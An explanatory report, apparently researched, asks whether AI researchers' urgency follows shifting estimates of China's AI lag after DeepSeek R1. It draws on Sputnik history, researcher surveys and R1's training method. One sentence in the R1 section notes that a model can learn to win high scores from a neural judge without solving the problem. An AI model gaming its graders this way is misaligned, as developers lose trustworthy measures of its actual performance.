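# DeepSeek, estimates of the US-China AI gap, and whether AI researchers' urgency follows them

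## The question and how it can be tested

Threat-based motivation is the willingness to work harder, or to work for one's own government, out of fear that an adversary will get a decisive technology first. In the United States, politicians and heads of technology companies often appeal to this fear when they talk about artificial intelligence (AI), naming China as the adversary. It is less clear whether the appeal works on the people who build AI. If it does, researchers should see their work as more urgent when China seems to be catching up and less urgent when China seems to be falling further behind.

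The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a chance to check this on January 20, 2025, when it released R1, a language model that came close to the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models of the time (Siegler, *DeepSought*, 2026). Within days, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). Published estimates of how far China was behind the frontier later grew, then shrank again. This reversal makes the case useful, because if a threat only grows, researchers who respond to it can't be told apart from those who simply become more anxious over time.

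### Measuring the threat

There are two common ways to measure how far China is behind the US in AI. The score gap is the difference between the scores of the best American and best Chinese models on a test, in points or percent. The lag in months is how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current level.

Suppose the best American model scores 60 points on a test in January and 75 in July, and the best Chinese model scores 60 in July. The score gap in July is 15 points and the lag is six months. If the American model had scored 90 in July, the score gap would have doubled to 30 points, but the lag would still have been six months. Two researchers could therefore see the same results and be alarmed to different degrees.

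The lag just defined is backward-looking. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes it from a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking lag is closer to what a frightened person wants to know, but it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and the pace of progress on both sides. American models seldom have exactly the same score as the Chinese model, so scaling01 reports the backward-looking lag as a range, based on the American models that score just below and just above the Chinese one. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, the range was about 1.2 to 1.6 months on one index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on another. The ranges differ because the indexes combine different tests in different ways.

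A researcher who has seen only one of those figures, or neither, will not feel the threat that an analyst has calculated. So any test has to distinguish the published estimate, the threat a researcher perceives, and any urgency that follows.

### Four hypotheses

A simple relation covers most of the possibilities:

urgency = a + b × perceived threat

Perceived threat is how likely a researcher thinks it is that the rival will get the decisive technology first. Other things being equal, it rises when the lag shrinks. The term a is the urgency the researcher would feel with no foreign rival, for example from curiosity or ambition. The coefficient b is how much urgency changes when perceived threat changes by one unit. It may have one value when the threat rises and another when it falls. If so, urgency must be calculated step by step, by adding each change to the previous level.

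The first possibility is that urgency follows the estimates in both directions. In that case, b is positive and about the same for rises and falls, so a reassuring estimate undoes the effect of an alarming one. The usual talk of a race, taken literally, implies this pattern.

Urgency may instead work like a ratchet, rising with bad news but not falling with good news. In that case, b is positive for rises but close to zero for falls. People who changed jobs or started programmes during a scare may not undo those decisions when it passes.

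Or urgency may stay fixed once researchers have accepted the race narrative, the account of AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. Here b is close to zero in both directions and a is high, because researchers take the narrative for granted. The following invented figures show how the three patterns differ. Perceived threat runs from 0 to 10. The value of b is either 0 or 0.5, and a is 3 in the first two rows and 7 in the last.

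| Pattern | Before (threat 4) | First alarm (threat 8) | Reassurance (threat 5) | Second alarm (threat 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency follows the estimates | 5 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Ratchet | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Fixed by the race narrative | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The reassurance in the middle separates the top row from the other two. Telling a ratchet from a fixed narrative is harder. In a milder kind of ratchet, a researcher's urgency depends on the worst threat they have seen so far, so a second alarm no bigger than the first would leave it at 7. From the first alarm onward, this researcher looks exactly like one who accepted the race narrative years ago. We could tell them apart only with evidence from before January 2025.

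Some evidence suggests that the narrative is fixed, at least among politicians. Joe Biden said in a farewell address on January 15, 2025, five days before R1, that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) compares this with a Senate hearing in May 2025 where Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating or winning against China. The language was much the same before and after R1. Liu and Widder write that "the frame has outlived the model", and that people in Washington and Silicon Valley have responded to each big Chinese release since by asking who is winning. As an explanation, they propose that officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, and then point to the spending and restrictions as proof of the race.

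A belief that sustains itself in this way needs little evidence about the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly observes that the idea that the two countries are already racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has taken hold in the United States, although China is not clearly talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. Urgency that doesn't change with estimates of the gap can still be reasonable, because a lead of a few months may be too short to relax on.

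The fourth hypothesis is that urgency depends mainly on things other than China. Urgency can then still rise and fall a good deal, but through changes in a, with no steady connection to the estimates of the lag. Rivalry between American companies is an obvious candidate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who thinks the race towards human-level AI is chiefly among companies with headquarters in the United States, "being run against each other". If this rivalry drives urgency, an OpenAI researcher's urgency should jump when Anthropic or Google releases a strong model and barely move when DeepSeek does. Pay is another candidate.

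Researchers may also feel urgency because they fear the systems they are building. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Someone with views like these has more reason for urgency when progress is faster, whichever country is ahead.

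### A case that has already run its course

Physicists on the atomic bomb project of the Second World War faced a version of this test. Many of them had joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that this fear faded at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Allies designed the weapon. He reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. When it became evident towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

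Rotblat's urgency fell as the threat did. He was puzzled that colleagues who had started with the same motive stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues had come to think that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. In the relation above, curiosity and career belong to a, and they were enough to keep people at work after the German threat had gone. For those who cited Japan, a new adversary had replaced the old one, so the threat they perceived may hardly have fallen.

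These are one man's recollections from some forty years later, and they rest on private conversations. Rotblat also thought that only a minority of scientists worried about such things, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Still, the episode is a reason not to expect too much from good news. It also shows how many different motives can produce the same behaviour, in this case continuing to work.

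### What one can observe

Nobody can read a researcher's urgency directly. One has to infer it from surveys, public statements, open letters, job moves and recruitment figures.

A survey designed to test this would put the same question about China to the same researchers shortly before and after a reassessment, meaning a published change in the estimate of how far China is behind or ahead. No such survey seems to exist, and the nearest substitutes are all imperfect. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 4,260 AI researchers surveyed in June and July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek released R1. For one question, respondents wrote down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 0.2% (about seven people) concerned geopolitics, compared with 10.6% for malicious use.

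That figure is striking if you assume that fear of China drives the field, but it counts only top worries, so it leaves out researchers who ranked China second. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey has limited coverage of staff at the leading companies. It also provides no evidence about b, because nobody has surveyed the same people again since.

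The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that ends at 10. They answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. The panel began after DeepSeek's release and the repeated question was not about China, so it cannot settle this report's question. It does suggest that considered opinions move slowly, even over nine months of fast progress. An unchanged answer about China might therefore reflect ordinary inertia rather than a race narrative.

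One could also ask people how they would react. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the Council on Foreign Relations asked experts how various events would affect AI governance, and 53% believed that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. Researchers could answer a similar question about their own urgency, though people don't always feel the way they expected to.

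There are more polls of the general public, but they are less relevant. When RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans for *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 38% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 10 out of 10. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for their country to be the AI leader. China's lag behind the US was the same for both parties, so the latest estimate of it does not explain the 20-point difference.

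Public statements have the great advantage of being plentiful for every month since R1, but most come from executives and politicians rather than current researchers. They also serve the speakers' interests. At the hearing of May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the industry's part in such warnings back to at least 2021, when a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said China's progress "should concern all Americans". The speakers may well have been sincere, but someone who gains from the warning has a reason to repeat it whatever the lag, which would make b look like zero.

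Officials' alarm also can't be used to measure everyone else's. Liu and Widder compared how four groups wrote about DeepSeek in the months after its release. American officials treated the Nvidia chips behind R1 as a chokepoint that was failing, while users of the American forum Reddit were mostly interested in Nvidia's share price.

Open letters are more direct evidence about researchers, who sign them by name. But a signature shows agreement with someone else's text, at a time the signer did not choose. People also rarely circulate letters to say they have become less worried, so a study that relied on letters would tend to find that urgency rises and does not fall, whether or not that was true.

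Changing jobs is harder than signing a letter, so it is better evidence of conviction, but it is difficult to know what the conviction was. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which followed the careers of AI researchers of Chinese origin, notes that individuals' reasons for returning to China are "varied and often personal". Moves also lag behind decisions, sometimes by many months. Recruitment figures for government service depend on budgets and vacancies as well as on people's wish to serve, so applications would be more informative than hires.

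All these indicators are hard to interpret because reassessments coincide with other events. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of a US presidential inauguration. Kimi K3 appeared seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and about five weeks after the American government had suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A researcher who felt more urgency in late July 2026 could have been reacting to K3, Sol or the suspension. Even Rotblat's departure can't be attributed to the German news alone. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, which Rotblat felt was a betrayal of an ally.

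A strong Chinese model suggests both that China is closer to the US and that powerful AI is easier to build than people had thought. The second implication could alarm a researcher who does not care which country leads.

Most of these complications increase urgency, since AI has become steadily more capable and lucrative over the period. A rise in urgency after an alarming estimate is therefore weak evidence for threat-based motivation. A fall after a reassuring estimate would be much stronger evidence, because little else would explain it. If urgency doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. It could reflect a ratchet or a fixed narrative, or fear of China may have declined while growing worry about AI itself kept urgency high.

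## Before DeepSeek: Sputnik, the race story and researchers' views up to 2024

Sputnik provides an earlier test of whether urgency follows estimates of a rival's strength. The satellite's launch in 1957 caused alarm in the United States, but in 1961 American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missiles to a fraction of the earlier figure. We can therefore check whether the effort that the alarm set off slackened after the estimate fell.

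### Sputnik and the count of Soviet engineers

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, and a second satellite, carrying a dog, in early November. The day after the first launch, the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* ran eight-column headlines, which American Heritage compares with those for Pearl Harbor. The public seems to have been calmer than the press. Natural History cites a Gallup poll in Washington and Chicago in which 60% of respondents expected the United States to achieve the next big success in space.

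People who worried about Soviet science could already quote figures suggesting that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many people a year in science and engineering as the United States. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012), which draws on David Kaiser's earlier article *The Physics of Spin*, traces the ratio to tables compiled by Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard. Between 1955 and 1961, DeWitt and Alexander Korol, a Russian émigré at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published three long studies of how the Soviet Union trained its scientists and engineers. The CIA secretly funded both men's research centres.

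In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Kaiser explains where the ratio came from. The United States had three times as many full-time students as the Soviet Union, but its lead shrank to about 4 to 3 when part-time and correspondence students were included. Nearly three-quarters of Soviet students were in technical fields, compared with about a quarter of Americans. So about 2.25 of every three Soviet students were in technical fields, compared with one of every four Americans, which gives a Soviet advantage of a little over two to one.

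DeWitt and Korol both warned against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons of the two countries' figures. Soviet and American degrees were not equivalent, and standards at some Soviet institutions were doubtful. By 1960 more than half of Soviet students were taking courses part-time or by post, many without laboratory work and with one instructor for 80 students. Korol refused to print the figures side by side, while DeWitt printed them with a long appendix on the pitfalls of comparing them.

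People also misunderstood the ratio, which counted graduates in engineering, agriculture and health but not in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics. Kaiser finds that dropping agriculture and health and adding the natural sciences cuts the Soviet advantage by a factor of ten. In physics, the United States was producing twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union. Readers could have worked out both figures from DeWitt's published tables.

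Few people did. In November 1954, almost three years before Sputnik, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about Russia overtaking America in training technicians. Officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission then repeated the ratio in speeches and testimony without the caveats. After the launch, prominent physicists repeated it too. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, used it in radio addresses, although his handwritten notes show he didn't know who had calculated it or how.

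Other physicists saw the scare as an opportunity. I. I. Rabi, a Nobel laureate who knew President Eisenhower personally, urged him on October 15, 1957 to use Sputnik as a pretext for expanding scientific training. According to Kaiser's lecture for MIT OpenCourseWare, notes of the meeting show that Rabi, or some of his colleagues, did not think there was a shortage to worry about. Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, wrote to colleagues about an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence public opinion.

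Kaiser does not accuse these men of misconduct, since lobbying for their profession was part of their job. But someone who took Bethe's broadcasts and Rabi's advice to Eisenhower at face value would count both as signs of fear, and would probably be wrong at least about Rabi.

The lobbying worked, and in September 1958 Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education in fields that Congress considered important for defence. It was the first significant federal aid to education in about a century. Over four years it paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year, when American universities awarded only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. Kaiser calculates that this raised the country's capacity to fund such students by 70%. He quotes the historian Barbara Clowse, who concluded that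 the act's supporters had been "willing to strain the evidence to establish a new policy".

### The missile gap and its correction

A second alarming estimate was the "missile gap", which Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, describes as a growing belief that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. The belief came from comparing planned American forces with mistaken projections of Soviet ones. Soviet secrecy and boasting made it hard to disprove, and the Soviets had successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957. The American government responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

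Better evidence came from U-2 spy planes and the Corona satellites. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 operational Soviet ICBM launchers. A memorandum from that September, in the State Department's records, calls this range "probably too high". The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* gives the revised estimate as 10 to 25. American Heritage and the CIA history both point out that the missile gap had been in America's favour.

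The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed with the revision. He thought the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125. Even those agencies forecast that the Soviet force would start growing quickly in late 1962, once a new missile was ready, and they confirmed that 250 to 300 medium-range launchers already existed, most of them within range of Europe. The current number of launchers was much more reassuring than the forecast. The backward-looking and forward-looking lags in AI can differ in the same way.

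### What happened to physics afterwards

American physics kept growing after the missile estimate was revised. Kaiser counts 78 institutions awarding doctorates in physics in 1960 and 148 in 1970. The number of new physics doctorates rose until 1971, ten years after the revision, and then fell by 47% by 1980, compared with 8% across all fields.

There are reasons to doubt that fear among physicists explains this apparent ratchet. The growth had begun long before Sputnik. Between 1945 and 1951, the annual number of physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years, whereas at the 1930s rate doubling would have taken eighteen years.

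In Britain, which was within range of Soviet medium-range missiles, physics doctorates grew no faster than doctorates in general in the decade after Sputnik, and in Canada they grew more slowly. If the satellite had frightened students into physics, one would expect some effect in those countries. The simplest explanation is that only the American government paid for a large expansion, though perhaps British students did not see themselves as contestants in a race between superpowers.

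The way the boom ended also suggests that money mattered. The Defense Department had supported nearly all physics graduate students since the war, and in the late 1960s its auditors began to question what it was getting in return. Students protested against the Pentagon's presence on campus. The government withdrew draft deferments from undergraduates in 1967 and from graduate students two years later, so studying physics no longer kept young men out of Vietnam. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy then led to cuts in defence and education budgets. By 1971 the American Institute of Physics had 1,053 registered job seekers and 53 jobs to offer them.

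Better relations with the Soviet Union reduced the threat, so the threat did have some influence on the fall. But that influence came about a decade late and worked through budgets. Part of the delay came from the length of a doctorate, which took about five years, so students who finished in 1971 had started around 1966. The revised estimate was also Top Secret, so students may not have perceived any drop in the threat in 1961.

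The Sputnik case therefore doesn't isolate b, the effect of perceived threat on urgency. It does show that a government can respond to a scare by creating fellowships and jobs, which can attract people for years whether or not they share the original fear. Such incentives could also explain any rise in the number of AI researchers working for the state after January 2025.

### The race narrative from 2017 to 2024

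The story of an AI race with China also began well before DeepSeek. Transformer dates it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles reacted at once. A sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

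Other executives used the argument for different purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

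In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, turned the race story into policy recommendations, including a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking machines. The central policy of the race came in October 2022, when the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. This was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had not yet used a chatbot of this kind.

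ChatGPT did change the argument. Three ideas became popular among American officials and their advisers: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. Someone who believes all three has reason to worry even about a rival that is far behind, because losing would be so harmful that a small chance of it matters. In the earlier relation, b may go up while the perceived probability that China gets there first stays the same.

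Two essays published in 2024 brought this reasoning to a wide audience. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI would be a decisive strategic technology and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise AGI's importance, and he called for spending on the order of a trillion dollars on computing and energy to beat China. He is the clearest case before 2025 of someone from a leading laboratory publicly giving the threat as the reason for urgent work. He then started an investment fund, which reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion when Transformer wrote about it and mostly held energy, chip and data-centre companies.

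In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an "entente strategy", crediting the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. Under this strategy, a group of allied countries would build powerful AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. States that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

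All of this assumed that the United States was ahead. Export controls on advanced chips are useful only against a country that cannot yet make equivalent chips. The entente could offer its bargain only from a position of strength, and Aschenbrenner's warning that China would wake up implied that it had not yet. The State Council's plan treated leadership as a goal for 2030. Some people, including Altman and Wang, made claims about the present, but the usual fear was about what China might do later.

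Transformer's account comes from a critic who helped write a paper arguing that the industry used the race narrative to get the policies it wanted. The account's dates and budgets are easier to trust than the motives it suggests, and the critic acknowledges that some who told the story had legitimate concerns. The dates are enough to show that R1 could not have created the urgency about China among politicians, executives and their advisers, which was already high when they believed China was well behind.

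### What AI researchers said before 2025

Not everyone who built AI adopted this outlook. In 2018, a year after the Chinese plan, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and classify objects. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The same year, Microsoft employees objected to their company's bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but Microsoft bid anyway and won. Surveys are a better guide to what other employees think, because protests show the views of the most motivated.

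*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the earliest evidence on this question, reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The response rate was 17%. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to develop AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected less to other military uses, and least to logistics.

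The survey also asked researchers to rate 13 AI governance issues on a scale up to 3. Competition between the United States and China came last, with an average of 1.77, whereas the American public had given it 2.52. The paper cautions about the item's wording, and researchers might have considered other problems more pressing without dismissing this one. Even so, the group that knew most about AI seems to have been less concerned about the rivalry than the voters whom politicians were warning about it.

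Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked more directly about state service. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American cities between March and May 2020 for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, and received 160 responses, a rate of 4%. (A later CSET summary, *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, gives 164 responses and 1.4%.) When asked about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. These responses were considerably more favorable than the Maven protest would suggest.

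One question, from a survey by Aiken and colleagues, comes close to measuring b. It asked which of nine factors, including an increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries, would make respondents more willing to work on Pentagon projects. Of the 53 respondents who already felt positive about such projects, about 21 (40%) chose the foreign threat, compared with three (9%) of the 33 who felt negative. Respondents overall chose it less often than a stronger commitment to safety or a project with defensive uses, and their most popular choice was the chance to provide a global benefit such as disaster relief.

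By their own account, some of these professionals would have been more willing if the threat were greater, mainly those who needed little persuading. The question is a limited measure of b because it was hypothetical, did not name China, and did not cover whether a smaller threat would make them less willing.

The purpose of the work made a larger difference. In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one of five possible contracts. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the contract, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Only about 20 people saw each version, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

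Some respondents gave patriotic reasons for Pentagon work. When they described the best reason in their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good, and the most common specific form was doing good for the country. Just under half picked civic duty from a list of benefits, where the most common choice was interesting problems. People can want to serve their country even if no rival is catching up, so these answers are only partly evidence that a threat motivates them.

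Most respondents did not trust the Chinese government at all to develop AI in the public interest, and they rated it last among the organisations listed. But only a minority trusted the American military to do so, whereas a 2018 survey found that the American public trusted the military almost as much as it trusted university researchers. Someone who distrusts both governments may agree that China is dangerous without concluding that they should help the Pentagon.

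RAND found a similar combination in a larger sample of software engineers, not all of whom worked on AI. It surveyed 1,178 people from defence contractors, Silicon Valley companies and leading computer science departments between December 2020 and April 2021. More than 75% of each group saw China and Russia as serious threats, ExecutiveGov (2022) reports, yet at least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. The response rate was 1.1%, according to CSET. If the sample is even roughly representative, most engineers saw a threat but disagreed about which work it justified.

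### A baseline for 2025 and 2026

The politicians and executives who told the race story had accepted it years before January 2025, so we could learn little from their continued alarm after R1. The researchers who answered surveys mostly recognised China as a threat, but few gave it as their own main concern. That was still true when O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2024, after the export controls and Aschenbrenner's essay.

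This makes one of the four hypotheses easier to test. If researchers feel strong urgency about China in 2025 and 2026, the reason cannot be a narrative they had all accepted long before. They must have changed their minds after R1, either permanently, as in a ratchet, or in step with the estimates. If they still rarely mention China, any urgency they feel probably has other sources.

The most informative change would be among people who had been unwilling to work for the state. The CSET figures suggest that a foreign threat mostly makes people who already like the idea more willing, so a few more enthusiastic volunteers would fit the old pattern. Small changes in the overall share mean little, because the 38% who felt positive came from 140 answers, which gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points from chance alone. A new survey of the same size would have to differ by roughly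 eleven points to rule out chance, and with so few people replying to either survey, even that difference might only reflect who chose to answer.

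## January 2025: DeepSeek's models and the first reactions

DeepSeek, a company backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released two important models within about a month. V3, a general-purpose language model, came out in December 2024 and received little public attention. R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further to solve problems step by step, came out on January 20, 2025 and caused alarm. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run them. DeepSeek also published papers on how it built them, so researchers could assess the models without relying on headlines.

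### V3 and the $5.6 million figure

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most models use all of them for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion (5.5%) for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

V3 can do this because it is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a layer scores every expert, runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. Some shared experts process every token. Running only a few experts at a time saves computing because the work per token depends mainly on the parameters in use.

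The design works badly if the same experts keep getting the highest scores while others go unused. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had the model add a small adjustment to each expert's score when choosing which experts to run. After each training step, they lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. They also saved computing by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual, more precise 16-bit ones.

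DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a type that American export controls allowed China to buy until October 2023. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, or 180,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The main training run therefore took about 55 days and 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final stage of training took 5,000. The total cost was:

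2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek says in the V3 report that the total covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries, because it counts only chip time.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to reason

R1 was DeepSeek's counterpart to o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before giving its answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe first training an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

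Each training step began with 32 questions in fields such as mathematics, programming and logic. The model, initially the base version of V3, produced 16 answers to each question, writing out its reasoning before each final answer. A program then checked the final answers by comparing those in mathematics with the known solution and running code on test cases. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

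The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Training then changes the model's parameters to make the text of the correct answers, including their reasoning, more probable and the text of the wrong answers less probable. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too abruptly. The model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every answer's reward then equals the average.

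DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason, using rewards that depended on the final answer and the format. Answers in which the model checked its work or tried another approach were presumably correct more often, so training made this behaviour more common. Over 10,400 steps the model's reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

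Guo and colleagues did not use another neural network to judge these answers, because a model can learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem. But their method works best where a program can check the answer, and essays are much harder to check this way than equations.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team first trained V3 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next they had the model answer many more questions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. In a later version of the paper, the team reports that this additional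 training, including R1-Zero, used 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at the same assumed price.

Guo and colleagues compare R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
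| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming but clearly behind on factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because o1 was difficult to use from mainland China, so the conditions may have differed on some tests. But R1 did well on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. On January 24 it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for answer length and formatting.

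### The reaction, day by day

People who follow the technical side of AI responded first. On January 21, the newsletter Interconnects welcomed R1 as a true replication of o1 in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. Three days later, the entrepreneur Neal Khosla posted that DeepSeek was a Chinese state operation faking its low costs to make American AI unprofitable.

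The wider alarm began that weekend, when DeepSeek's free app became the most downloaded app on Apple's US App Store. On Sunday, January 26, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). The same day, the technology publication The Information reported that Meta had assembled four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek's work.

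On Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. According to the BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger*, this was the largest such loss in US stock market history. Shares in the chipmaker Broadcom fell more than 19%, Nusca (2025) reports, and energy companies' shares fell too.

Donald Trump, a week into his second term, told House Republicans that evening that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. In the same speech, he called the development "a positive" and hoped American companies could find the same solution instead of spending billions, according to Fortune (2025). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, posted that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks argued that the order had "hamstrung" American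 companies, while China would obviously not restrict its own (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*).

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied late on Monday. He called R1 impressive for its price, promised OpenAI would deliver much better models and wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He also said OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

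### Commercial and national alarm

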